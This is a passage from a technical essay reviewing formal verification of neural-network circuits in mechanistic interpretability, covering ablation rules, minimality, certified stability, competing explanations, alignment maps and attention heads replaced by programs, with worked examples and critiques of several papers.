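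Enlarging the boxes quickly weakens the result. In a separate experiment at that layer, Ladner and Althoff gave every sentence a box of the same radius. When they increased the radius from 0.1 to 0.5, the median certified δ rose from about 320 to 51,200 for the standard autoencoder and from 95 to about 18,100 for the retrained one. A larger box also produces a larger set of outputs, so the next box has to grow too.

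They suggest using more computing time to get tighter bounds, which would help if the verifier's approximations are the main problem. They also suggest retraining blocks of the language model so that its outputs spread less. That might well complete the chain of guarantees, but the guarantee would then hold for the retrained model, so the explanation would be useful only if a developer deployed that model.

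## What does a proof about a pruned circuit establish?

The next link in the chain is the step from a network, or a surrogate for it, to a circuit. Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and comparing its output with the intact network's. A verifier can make this comparison for every input in a declared domain. Even a proof that the outputs agree doesn't show that the intact network produces the behaviour in the same way as the circuit.

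### The ablation rule is part of the claim

Every component outside the circuit needs some value. Zero is the simplest choice, but some components are never near zero in normal operation, so the circuit receives inputs unlike any in training. The average over a dataset is usually closer to normal, but it can be a value that never occurs. For example, a signal that is always 1 or −1 may average 0. Researchers can also copy the values from a run on a different input, which they call patching, though many use that word for all three methods.

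Whether a circuit passes can depend on the values that replace the pruned parts. Suppose a network prefers the double quotation mark whenever s + b − 3 is positive, where s is 1 for a double opening mark and −1 for a single one, and b is 3 on every prompt. Take the circuit that contains only s. If we set b to its average, the sum is s, and the circuit always agrees with the network. If we set b to zero, the sum is s − 3, which is negative for both marks, so the circuit is wrong on every double-quoted string. Both results are correct, but they concern different claims, so "the circuit agrees with the network" is incomplete unless it specifies how the pruned parts were replaced.

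*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines two properties that a verifier can prove. Let G be the network, C the circuit, and f_C(x | α) the output of C on input x when the components outside C have the values α.

- C is input-robust on a domain Z if |f_C(z | α) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z, with α fixed in advance.
- C is patching-robust at an input x if |f_C(x | α) − f_G(x)| ≤ δ for every α that the outside components can produce together on some input in Z.

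The first property varies the input and keeps the ablation constant. The second keeps the circuit's input constant and varies the ablation.

Standard verifiers accept one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues stack the network and a copy of the circuit into a single larger network. For input robustness, the two halves share an input, and the verifier must prove that their outputs never differ by more than δ on the domain. For patching robustness, the circuit half runs on x while the full network runs on z, and extra connections copy the values of components outside the circuit from the full network into the circuit half. A third copy lets the verifier check both properties in one query.

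### Four kinds of "minimal"

The whole network passes any of these tests, so a useful circuit also has to be small. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal" and illustrate them with a toy network. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six components:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

The symbol ⊕ is exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 if exactly one of its two arguments is 1. The network outputs the XOR of all six components. Any value XORed with itself gives 0, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the output is x₂. A circuit keeps a subset of the components and sets the others to zero. It passes if it outputs x₂ on all four inputs.

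| Kind | Requirement for a passing circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is indispensable | All six: removing v₁ breaks the circuit, removing v₆ does not |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No passing circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

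The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ fails if it loses any one component, but it still passes if v₂ and v₃ go together. The circuit v₂, v₄ computes x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. Neither component does this alone, so nothing can go, yet v₁ achieves the same result with one component. (Hadad and colleagues use v₁ to v₅ as their quasi-minimal example, but removing any one of those five breaks the circuit, so it is locally minimal as well.)

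Stronger kinds of minimality require more verifier calls. A binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit, and the number of calls grows with the logarithm of the network's size. The greedy search, which most of the experiments use, starts from the whole network and tries removing each component once, keeping a removal only if the verifier proves that the smaller circuit still passes. Repeating these passes until one removes nothing gives a locally minimal circuit, but the number of calls can grow with the square of the network's size.

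One pass of the greedy search is enough for subset-minimality if the test is monotonic, which means that adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail. The toy network's test is not monotonic, because v₁ alone passes but v₁ and v₂ together fail. Hadad and colleagues prove that a test requiring both input and patching robustness is monotonic under two conditions. The patching domain must contain the input domain, and any mixture of component values taken from different inputs in the patching domain must arise from some single input in that domain.

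That second condition is very hard to meet. In an ordinary layered network, the first layer's values determine the second layer's. If the first layer's values come from one image and the second layer's from another, a single image can produce both only if the second layer's values are the same for the two images. The condition therefore fails unless the second layer is constant over the domain. The experiments do not check this condition, so the theorem does not show that the circuits found in them are subset-minimal.

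To find the smallest possible circuit, Hadad and colleagues search for blocking sets, groups of components whose removal breaks every circuit. A passing circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set, so the smallest collection that does this gives a lower bound on circuit size. If that collection passes, it is a smallest circuit. Some greedy circuits in their experiments matched the bound. The argument again requires monotonicity. Even for a tiny digit classifier, the search took thousands of verifier calls per image with blocking sets of at most three neurons.

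### What the experiments certified

Three of the four test networks classify images: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The fourth, TaxiNet, estimates a control value for a taxiing aircraft from pictures of a runway. For each circuit, Hadad and colleagues took three test images, of the same class in the classification tasks, and defined a small box around each by letting every pixel vary by up to a fixed amount between 0.001 and 0.015. They set the components outside the circuit to zero. The baseline uses the same greedy search but compares outputs only on the three images themselves.

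| Network | Components | Baseline: circuit size | Baseline: share that passes on the boxes | Proved: circuit size | Proved: time per circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 min |

All of the proved circuits pass on the boxes, but this follows from the method, which never accepts a removal without a proof. The baseline's failures are more informative. Circuits that match the network on three images usually stop matching it somewhere within a range of pixel changes that, for CIFAR-10, are almost invisible. Fixing this takes only one to three extra components on average, but the search takes thousands of times as long as the baseline, which needs less than half a second. The baseline is a weak comparison,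 however, because it never tries a perturbed image. A search that included some adversarial images would probably close part of the gap with far less computation.

In the classification tasks, a circuit can also satisfy the bound δ and still predict a different class from the full network. The proof limits only the change in the correct class's logit, to at most 2 for digits and photographs and 5 for traffic signs, while the other logits can change by any amount. Hadad and colleagues tried two stricter measures on the digits. The first required the circuit to keep about half of the network's original gap between the top two classes. The baseline circuits had 5.2 neurons and 73 per cent of them passed, while the proved circuits needed 12.0 neurons. The second allowed no logit to change by more than 4, and the proved circuits then needed 28.1 of the 34 neurons.

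Larger domains have a similar effect. Widening the digit boxes from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the average proved circuit from 15.8 neurons to 28.8, and at 0.01 the TaxiNet circuits kept 7.9 of 8 filters. A circuit of that size is nearly the whole network, so proving that it agrees with the network explains very little. Even at the smaller settings, each circuit is specific to three images, so there are 100 separate digit circuits rather than a single circuit for recognising a 3.

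For patching robustness, they compared circuits found with zero or average ablation against circuits proved for a whole range of patched values. Between 33 and 63 per cent of the circuits found with ablation also passed the test over the whole range, depending on the network and the type of ablation. The CIFAR-10 figures leave out the 31 per cent of cases in which the verifier ran out of time. The proved circuits were about the same size as the others, and on the digits they were smaller, with 17.0 neurons compared with about 20 for both zero and average ablation.

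A smaller circuit is not better here, because the patched values come from images almost identical to the one under test. A component can be essential for recognising the digit and still drop out of the circuit, since its replacement is nearly the value it would have had. The test gets easier as the box shrinks, so the digit circuits shrink too, from an average of 23.2 neurons at a width of 0.05 to 17.0 at 0.01 and 11.3 at 0.005. In a related experiment that required both kinds of robustness, one run removed every component and still passed. Hadad and colleagues excluded that run, but the same effect must be present to some degree in the others. The equivalent for quotation marks would be to patch only from prompts that open with a double mark, which would allow the circuit to omit the type signal. A patching proof tells us about mechanism only if the patching domain includes inputs on which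 the relevant variables take other values.

The verifier, α,β-CROWN, handles convolutional networks with up to millions of parameters, far more than the networks in the table have. Hadad and colleagues list transformers among the major remaining challenges.

### Stable is not the same as faithful

A different guarantee concerns the procedure that finds the circuit. Researchers usually define a behaviour by a set of examples, and swapping a few of these for equivalent ones can change the circuit considerably. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) wrap an existing discovery method so that its choices resist such edits. They delete each example with probability 0.6, run the discovery method on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. They certify a component as inside the circuit if they can infer from these runs, with high statistical confidence, that more than 95 per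 cent of such runs would select it, and as outside if more than 95 per cent would reject it. Otherwise the method abstains and leaves the component out.

The guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose someone replaces one example. In 60 per cent of the random runs, that example is deleted anyway, so the replacement makes no difference. The vote for a component can therefore change by at most 40 percentage points, and a component with more than 95 per cent keeps more than 55 per cent. For r edits, the vote can fall by at most 1 − 0.6^r, which gives the largest number of edits that leaves a majority intact:

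r = ⌊log(1.5 − 0.95) / log 0.6⌋ = ⌊1.17⌋ = 1

The experiments therefore certify stability against one edit to the dataset. (The theorem as printed covers fewer than r edits, which here would mean none, but the result it builds on includes r.) Anani and colleagues mention five edits as an example of a meaningful radius. With the same voting threshold, that would require deleting about 89 per cent of the examples in every run. Their proof also establishes less than their theorem states, because it rules out a component switching from "in" to "out" but not from "in" to "abstain". A component that falls from 96 to 57 per cent keeps its majority but is below the 95 per cent threshold, so it would drop out of the certified circuit.

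Certified circuits also classified images more accurately in the experiments. Anani and colleagues built circuits for 100 ImageNet classes in ResNet-101, an image classifier, and set every channel outside the circuit to zero. With the best scoring rule, the certified circuits classified 96 per cent of their own class's images correctly with 34 per cent of the channels. Ordinary circuits reached 86 per cent with 70 per cent of the channels, and the full network reached 81 per cent. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, the certified circuits scored 94 per cent and the full network 9 per cent.

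Anani and colleagues take this as a sign that the circuits capture the concept. But the circuits are right on 94 per cent of the images and the network on only 9 per cent, so the two must disagree on at least 85 per cent, which counts against the circuits as an account of the network. The high accuracy may not indicate much recognition either, because the certified circuits were right on only 1 per cent of ordinary ImageNet images from other classes. A program that answers "dog" to every picture would get similar results, scoring 100 per cent on dogs and 0 per cent on everything else.

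The toy XOR network shows that a discovery method can meet either guarantee without the other. If a method returns v₆ whatever the dataset, all 1,000 votes agree and the circuit is as stable as possible, but it always outputs 0 and is wrong whenever x₂ is 1. Another method might return v₁ if x₂ equals 1 in most of the examples, and v₂, v₄ otherwise. Both of these circuits match the network on every input, but they share no components. If the dataset is nearly balanced, one new example can switch the method from one circuit to the other. The votes would then split roughly evenly, and the certified circuit would be empty.

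### One behaviour, many circuits

The second method is unstable because the network contains two exact circuits for the same behaviour, and they lead to different explanations. In one explanation the network copies x₂, and in the other it computes x₁ and x₁ ⊕ x₂ and combines them.

The same thing happens in a trained network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then ran every possible circuit in it as a separate network. Of these, 85 always gave the right answer. For each of the 85, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' values. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

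They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons where they could place each algorithm's intermediate values. A placement counted as perfect if replacing those neurons' values with values from another input always changed the network's output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect placements, including some for each algorithm.

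The number of explanations rises steeply with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. They could not enumerate all the circuits in a larger network that classified the digits 0 and 1, but they found 3,209 valid ones in its last few layers alone.

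These totals somewhat overstate the disagreement. A circuit with a superfluous neuron counts separately from the same circuit without it, and the circuits only had to give the right answers, not reproduce the network's exact outputs. Requiring circuits to be minimal would remove many of them but still leave more than one, since Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity could not single out an explanation. There is also no strong reason to believe that the network uses the smallest circuit. In the toy network, for example, all of v₁ to v₅ affect the output.

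Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this matters. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or steer a model could likewise reasonably accept any explanation that works, as long as the competing explanations make the same predictions about whatever that person cares about. The two toy circuits give the same output on every ordinary input, but they make different predictions about what happens if somebody changes v₂ inside the running network. An engineer who plans to edit the model therefore needs to know which circuit is right.

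### What interventions add

We can test that disagreement by running the whole toy network on one input while giving v₂ the value it has on a second input, whose first bit is x₁′. If v₁ alone determined the output, this would not change it. But the network outputs x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₁′, so the answer flips whenever the two inputs differ in x₁. This refutes the claim that v₁ is the whole mechanism, which comparing ordinary inputs and outputs could not do.

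The intervention has to reach components that the explanation leaves out. Swapping only v₁ makes the network output the other input's x₂, as the first explanation predicts. The second explanation also correctly predicts every result of swapping v₂ and v₄, separately or together. Each explanation therefore passes all the tests on its own components. Both also pass the reverse test of Gao and colleagues, because deleting either circuit from the full network makes it always output 0. Méloux and colleagues therefore suggest stricter criteria that would require researchers to account for all of the network's states and justify each omission causally.

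In language models, researchers seldom find a variable in a single neuron, so they usually have to learn where it is. They train an alignment map, an invertible function φ that rewrites a layer's vector in new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the variable. They then replace those coordinates with the ones from another input, convert the vector back with φ⁻¹, and run the rest of the network. The score is the share of replacements after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. Training adjusts φ to raise this score, so the map is fitted to the same kind of result that later serves as evidence.

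With no limit on φ, the score is worthless. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that almost any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that each layer's vector still identifies the input exactly and that some vector at each layer can produce any given output. A sufficiently complicated φ can then recover the input from the vector, compute whatever the algorithm needs, and choose a vector on the way back that leads to the required answer. All the work of the algorithm happens in the map. (The other assumptions are that there are only countably many inputs and that the algorithm's steps can be matched to the network's layers in order.)

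Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They tested Pythia, a family of small language models, on completing sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" after an introduction that names Juana and Kristi. With a flexible nonlinear map, the algorithm perfectly fitted models with random, untrained weights. It also fitted, though less well, trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters that cannot do the task.

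The natural response is to restrict the maps. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps where there is reason to think that the network stores the variable linearly. In their 410-million-parameter model, the score for linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas the most flexible map scored nearly perfectly from the start. But some variables seem to be stored nonlinearly, and nobody has a principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow for those. Testing on new data provides a further check, since the flexible map scored poorly when the test sentences contained names that were absent from training.

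Linear maps turn out to be less safe than this suggests. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe how such a map can join two unrelated directions in a layer, one that merely distinguishes inputs and one that steers the output. Two-digit addition makes a convenient example. Suppose that a layer holds two numbers. The first, c, is 1 if the ones digits carry and 0 if not, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second, t, is the finished tens part of the answer, which the network has computed by another route. For 27 + 64, c = 1 and t = 9. Take the linear map

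φ(c, t) = (c, t − c)

which gives (1, 8). Now swap the first coordinate with that of 18 + 11, where nothing carries. The result is (0, 8), which φ⁻¹ converts back to c = 0 and t = 8, and the network answers 81. This is exactly what an algorithm that adds a carry would do, and the same holds for every pair of sums. It appears that the network uses c, when in fact φ⁻¹ changed t.

Sutter and colleagues found what looks like a case of this in Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. Rotations, the usual kind of alignment map, do not find a carry variable in it, but a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates does. Swapping that variable changes the model's answers as predicted. But deleting both coordinates lowered its accuracy on addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while deleting two random coordinates left it at about 99.1. This is strong evidence that the model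 does not use the variable, but not proof, because the model may have compensated for the loss, as they acknowledge. In a Pythia model, they also fitted the nonsensical rule that the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether the verb is plural. Under stricter assumptions, they prove that rotations can give misleading results too.

A verifier would not detect this kind of error. In the addition example, the intervention claim is true for every pair of inputs, so a proof of it would succeed even though the explanation is wrong. Changing c in the network's own coordinates while leaving t alone reveals the error, because the answer stays at 91. The network produces that answer through a bypass, a path that gives the same behaviour without the component the explanation names, in this case c.

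## What happens when a transformer's attention heads are replaced by programs?

The next step in the chain is to turn a circuit into a program that people can read. A researcher can write a program that imitates the circuit from outside the network, or install the program in place of an attention head. Somani tries both, first on a tiny transformer and then on one the size of GPT-2 small.

### Four properties of a circuit

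C is a circuit in which every deleted edge contributes zero. An edge is a connection between two parts of the network, such as an MLP layer and a later attention head. P is the reference program, D is the declared domain, and d is the projected decision. Somani sets out to prove four properties.

| Property | Claim |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the program | d(C, x) = P(x) for every x in D |
| Invariance | d(C, x) = d(C, x′) for all x and x′ in D that differ only in ways declared irrelevant |
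| Edge necessity | For every edge of C there is an x in D on which deleting that edge changes the decision |
| Robustness | For every x in D, the decision stays the same when each entry of the final residual vector moves by up to ε |

Some of these claims are much stronger than others. Invariance follows from agreement whenever the program ignores the irrelevant differences, because then d(C, x) = P(x) = P(x′) = d(C, x′). Edge necessity needs only one prompt per edge, and together with agreement it amounts to what Hadad and colleagues call local minimality. Robustness is the only property that covers infinitely many cases.

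None of the four involves the model the circuit came from. Somani treats the condition d(C, x) = d(M, x) separately, and warns that a circuit tuned only to match P may not do the task the way the model does.

### Direct verification of a small model

In the direct setting, a solver receives the circuit itself and searches for a violation. Somani's test model has about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. It learned to close quotations with a single or double mark and brackets with a square or curly one. The quote circuit has three edges and the bracket circuit has six, and both passed all four tests with ε = 0.01. Each task has only 128 possible inputs, so exhaustive testing could have established agreement, but establishing robustness required the solver.

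The robustness proof depended on luck in training. The model used BandNorm, a normalisation layer that Somani built from linear pieces, and the proof works only if a perturbation stays on one piece. After he retrained the model with the same design, 64 of the 128 inputs in each task lay too close to a boundary between pieces, and the verifier returned "unknown" even at a tenth of the original ε. He found no perturbation that changed a decision, so the retrained model may well be robust. A version without normalisation has no such boundaries, and it passed at every radius tested.

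### A surrogate between the circuit and the program

Some circuits contain operations that a solver cannot handle. For these, Somani fits a small ReLU network S to the circuit's decisions and makes two checks:

d(S, x) = d(C, x) for every x in D

P(x) = d(S, x) for every x in D

Substitution gives P(x) = d(C, x), provided both checks use the same D and the same candidate outputs. *Symbolic Circuit Distillation* (2026), a post about this method, describes typical domains as sequences of five to ten tokens from a small alphabet. Three kinds of token give 243 sequences of length five and 59,049 of length ten, so a computer can run the circuit and the surrogate on all of them. The candidate programs come from templates such as counters, toggles and small state machines, which read one token at a time and update a stored value.

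He applied the method to circuits from Gao and colleagues. The bracket program passed. The quote program matched all its data, but the solver found a counterexample: a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks. The surrogate gave the same answer as the circuit on that input, so the error was in the program. No other program from the templates matched on the whole domain either, though a more complicated program might.

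The counterexample may reveal little about how the circuit handles Python code. The circuit's detector responds to tokens that combine an opening parenthesis and a quotation mark, whereas the counterexample contains a quotation mark alone. The refutation is valid for the declared domain, but that domain may include strings unlike those in the original task.

The surrogate and the solver are also not needed to show that P and C agree if S can be compared with C on every input in D, because P can be compared with C directly on the same inputs. The surrogate is useful for a property such as robustness, which can't be settled by checking a list of inputs, or when someone can justify the claim that S matches C without running every input. If S and C are compared only on a sample, the proof applies to S, and the evidence that its result carries over to C is statistical.

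A transformer can be trained to convert directly into code, so that no program has to be fitted to it afterwards. *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) does this by constraining each attention head to a rule that returns 0 or 1 for every pair of query and key values. The code then matches the discrete network by construction, though both can still give wrong answers. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) describes extracted programs that score perfectly on sampled tests but fail on some inputs in the full domain. On one task, labeling each value in a list with the number of times it occurs, models retrained with added examples of larger counts answered every input in the checked domain correctly.

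### Making a GPT-2-sized model easier to verify

Three parts of GPT-2 do not fit into exact linear arithmetic. One is softmax, which uses exponentials to turn attention scores into weights. Somani replaces it with sparsemax, which maps the scores to the nearest list of non-negative weights that sums to one. Scores of 0.6 and 0.2 become weights of 0.7 and 0.3, while scores of 2 and 0.5 become 1 and 0. Softmax would always leave some weight on the second position.

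The second part is the smooth nonlinear function in the MLP layers. Somani replaces it with LeakyReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a constant. The third is normalisation, which involves division and a square root.

| Model | Loss on held-out web text | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 baseline | 3.1340 | |
| Sparsemax | 3.1973 | +0.0633 |
| Sparsemax and LeakyReLU | 3.1969 | +0.0629 |
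| Sparsemax, LeakyReLU and BandNorm | 3.3300 | +0.1960 |
| Sparsemax and LeakyReLU, normalisation removed | 3.2056 | +0.0716 |

BandNorm raises the loss far more than any other change, so Somani removed normalisation after training instead. Each of the model's 25 normalisation layers divides a vector by the standard deviation of its entries. Over the first 3,400 steps of a 5,000-step training run, he gradually replaced that standard deviation with a fixed number for each layer. Dividing by a fixed number is linear, so he could then merge the division into the neighbouring weights. This added only 0.0087 to the loss.

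All the changes together raise the loss by 0.0716, which corresponds to a perplexity about 7 per cent higher. This increase is modest, but the resulting network has different weights from the baseline, so a proof about a circuit inside it does not carry over to GPT-2.

### Circuits that missed by one prompt

Somani next looked for sparse circuits in this larger model, under stricter rules than most interpretability work follows. He generated prompts automatically and set some aside as a "gate", which he ran only after finalizing the circuit and the program. He never reused a gate after seeing its results. A circuit had to get every prompt right.

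Circuits that made no mistakes on the development prompts scored 247 out of 256, 255 out of 256 and 511 out of 512 on fresh ones. Bracket circuits repeatedly failed on a single example, so before the final round Somani switched from preferring the sparsest candidate circuit to preferring the one with the largest worst-case margin. This reasoning is sound, because a search for the sparsest circuit tends to keep deleting edges until the circuit almost gets some prompt wrong, and it can then fail on a slightly different prompt. Even so, the quote circuit missed one prompt in the final round, and Somani stopped the trial as his rules required.

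The claim to be proved is agreement on every input, so one miss in 512 random prompts refutes it. That result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.9 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, which many researchers would accept.

For brackets, the only exact circuit Somani found keeps all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it does not localise the task to particular heads. This is surprising, since "find the opening mark and copy its type" describes both the bracket task and the quotation task. The ablation rule may partly explain the result, since setting many heads' outputs to zero also removes any constants they add. Replacing those outputs with their average values might have given a smaller circuit.

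### Programs inside the model, and the routes around them

After these failures, Somani stopped looking for a circuit simple enough to verify and built one. He replaced attention heads with "program heads". In a program head, a short fixed rule sets the attention weights, using only the identities and positions of the tokens. The head still has learned matrices for reading and writing vectors. If aᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j, and hⱼ is the vector at position j, the head adds

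Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_O W_V hⱼ

to the stream at position i. For a given prompt, the weights aᵢⱼ are constants, so the head is a linear function of the vectors it reads. The products of queries and keys are gone. In the small model, removing normalisation cut the number of logical constraints per edge from about 113,000 to 66,000, and program heads cut it to about 31,000.

In the small model, Somani accepted a program only if the decisions agreed exactly on every input in the finite domain. Although he did not require the program to reproduce the head's attention pattern, the accepted programs and the original heads attended to similar positions, with a Jaccard index of 0.69 to 0.88.

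Installing a program disturbs the rest of the model, so the model needs some retraining afterwards. Ordinary retraining rewards correct outputs, whichever part of the network produces them. In the small model, it restored the outputs almost perfectly, with a KL divergence of 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ in one run, but the model no longer depended on the program. Somani then changed the objective so that removing a program head would do damage, but the mechanism moved into a later head. He succeeded only after he penalised joint and individual bypasses in both the full model and the circuit, and replaced that later head with a program too.

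Retraining the whole GPT-2-sized model also created ways for it to bypass the programs. In an audit, removing both program heads changed only 24 of 1,280 decisions, or under 2 per cent, so a model's answers can depend very little on program heads that appear to produce them. Measuring accuracy with the programs in place would not reveal this.

### Calibration that cannot create a new bypass

Somani's solution is to freeze every parameter outside the program heads and train only the matrices W_V and W_O inside them. A cryptographic fingerprint lets anyone confirm that the frozen parameters are unchanged.

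To see why this works, write the model's output as g(x, w, p). Here w stands for the frozen parameters and p for everything the program heads add to the stream. Only p depends on the trained matrices. Removing the program heads sets p to zero, whatever those matrices contain, and leaves

g(x, w, 0)

Calibration changes neither w nor the zero, so the model without its programs gives the same output before and after calibration. A new bypass would change that output on at least one input, so calibration cannot create one. The argument uses only algebra, so it holds for every input, including those outside D.

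However, any route that existed before calibration remains. If the frozen model already gets 1,256 prompts right without its programs, it will still get them right without the programs after calibration. Somani therefore measures existing routes separately. The identity also covers only the removal of all program heads at once, so with two program heads, calibration could still shift work from one to the other. Nor does the identity guarantee that the programs do much, since training could in principle use them only to fix the last 24 prompts. Verifying a circuit that contains only the program's path solves this last problem, because every correct answer must then come through the program.

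### The three-edge circuit

The final quote circuit runs from the embeddings through the first MLP layer and then a program head to the logits. It has the same general shape as the quotation-mark circuit of Gao and colleagues.

Somani checks the circuit one prompt at a time. The tokens fix the positions that the program selects. Exact arithmetic on fractions then determines whether the input to each LeakyReLU is positive or negative, and so which of its two linear pieces applies. What remains is a calculation that gives two exact logits. (Whether this matches the rounded arithmetic of a running model is a separate question.)

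The circuit agreed with the reference program and passed the invariance check on all 1,280 prompts. Deleting any one of the three edges changed the decision on 640 prompts, half of the total, as one would expect from a single path. Cutting the path anywhere blocks all information about the opening mark, so the circuit gives the same answer every time. If the two marks are equally common, that answer is wrong for half the prompts.

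The robustness result has a short derivation. Without a final normalisation layer, the logit of token t is a linear function of the final residual vector r:

ℓ_t(r) = u_t · r + b_t

Let y be the circuit's choice, t the other mark, and m = ℓ_y(r) − ℓ_t(r) the margin. If we add to r a vector η whose entries all lie between −ε and ε, the margin becomes

m + (u_y − u_t) · η ≥ m − ε‖u_y − u_t‖₁

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of v. The worst case occurs when every entry of η has size ε and the sign opposite to the matching entry of u_y − u_t. The decision is therefore safe exactly when m > ε‖u_y − u_t‖₁, which gives a radius of

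ρ = m / ‖u_y − u_t‖₁

With more than two candidates, ρ is the smallest of these ratios. For example, if the margin is 1 and u_y − u_t is (2, −1, 0.5), the absolute values sum to 3.5 and the radius is 1/3.5, or about 0.29. This radius is exact, unlike the bounds from a layer-by-layer verifier.

The smallest radius over the 1,280 prompts was 0.01515, above the target of 0.01. This is about 5 per cent of the standard deviation of the full model's residual vector near the output, which was about 0.3. The guarantee would extend from the circuit to the full model if everything outside the circuit moved each entry of the final vector by less than 0.01515. That is very unlikely, because well over a hundred other heads and eleven other MLP layers write to the same residual stream.

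The whole check took 66.61 seconds. About 16 seconds went to simplifying the circuit, which was done once, and the rest went to the 1,280 prompts. The final comparisons took no measurable solver time because there was nothing left to search for. The results for agreement, invariance and edge necessity are therefore the same as exhaustive testing of the circuit would have given, but without rounding errors.

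The proof shows that this circuit, inside a rebuilt and calibrated model, chooses the right one of two quotation marks on 1,280 listed prompts. It doesn't show that either mark is the model's most likely next token, or that the full model relies on this path. There is no guarantee for prompts outside the list, and Somani keeps one such prompt on which the solver found a failure. There is also no test on fresh prompts. The list combines the development and gate prompts from the last localisation trial, and he used all of them to choose the program, calibrate it and verify the circuit. The score of 511 out of 512 was lower than 1,280 out of 1,280, but it came from prompts that had played no part in building the circuit.

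The circuit looks simple enough to check over a much larger domain. Its first MLP layer receives only embeddings, so the layer's output at a position depends only on that position and the token there. If the program selects a single position, the logits also depend only on that position and its token. The model was trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, so checking each kind of opening mark at each position would take a few thousand cases. These would cover every prompt of up to 1,024 tokens on which the program selects the right mark. The remaining step would be to prove when the program selects the right mark, which means reasoning about a few lines of code.

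Somani also suggests that the architectural changes may be unnecessary, because the proof never has to encode the frozen rest of the model. One could install a program head in an ordinary pretrained transformer. The transformer's MLP layer and final normalisation would still be part of the circuit, though, and would probably need bounds instead of exact fractions.

### Programs accepted on average fit

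*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) covers far more of a model, but without proving anything about it. The researchers produced programs for all 1,664 attention heads in four language models, the largest with 3 billion parameters. For each head, they gave another language model, usually Claude Sonnet 4, a summary of the head's attention on some children's stories and asked it to write a Python function that predicts the attention pattern from the text. The final library of programs cost about 150 dollars.

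They score a program by its overlap with the head. If A is the head's attention matrix and Â the program's, the score is

Σ min(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ) / Σ max(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ)

For GPT-2, the main text gives an average score of 0.69 for the best program per head, while an appendix gives 0.61. Since each row of both matrices sums to one, a score of s means that a fraction 2s/(1 + s) of the program's attention weight matches the head's. The two figures correspond to about 82 and 76 per cent.

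A program can score high on overlap and still miss the attention that affects the output. Suppose a head closes quotations by giving 90 per cent of its attention to the first token, which carries no useful information, and 10 per cent to the opening mark. A program that attends only to the first token scores 0.9/1.1 ≈ 0.82, though it ignores the opening mark. One that attends only to the opening mark may close every quotation correctly, yet it scores just 0.1/1.9 ≈ 0.05. The first program would fail Somani's test on decisions, and the second could pass.

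The best program for a head was one written for a different head in 95.8 per cent of cases for GPT-2 and 99.9 per cent for TinyLlama. Hayes and colleagues take this as a sign that some programs are general. It also suggests that the language model often interpreted individual heads' patterns poorly, since the programs written for a particular TinyLlama head had an average overlap of only 0.28 with it. The programs may also be less transparent than they appear, because they can call spaCy, a language-processing library whose parsers are usually trained neural networks. A function that parses the whole sentence can also use words after the position it is computing, which the original head in a model such as GPT-2 cannot use.

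Hayes and colleagues tested the programs inside the models by replacing heads with them, starting with the highest overlap. When they replaced a quarter of the heads, perplexity rose by as little as 16 per cent on average. When they used programs of the wrong type, it rose by more than 1,000 per cent after they had replaced only 5 to 10 per cent of the heads. Accuracy on six question-answering benchmarks held up until 30 to 40 per cent of the heads had been replaced, and they conclude that the method can "almost completely capture the functional role" of that share of heads.

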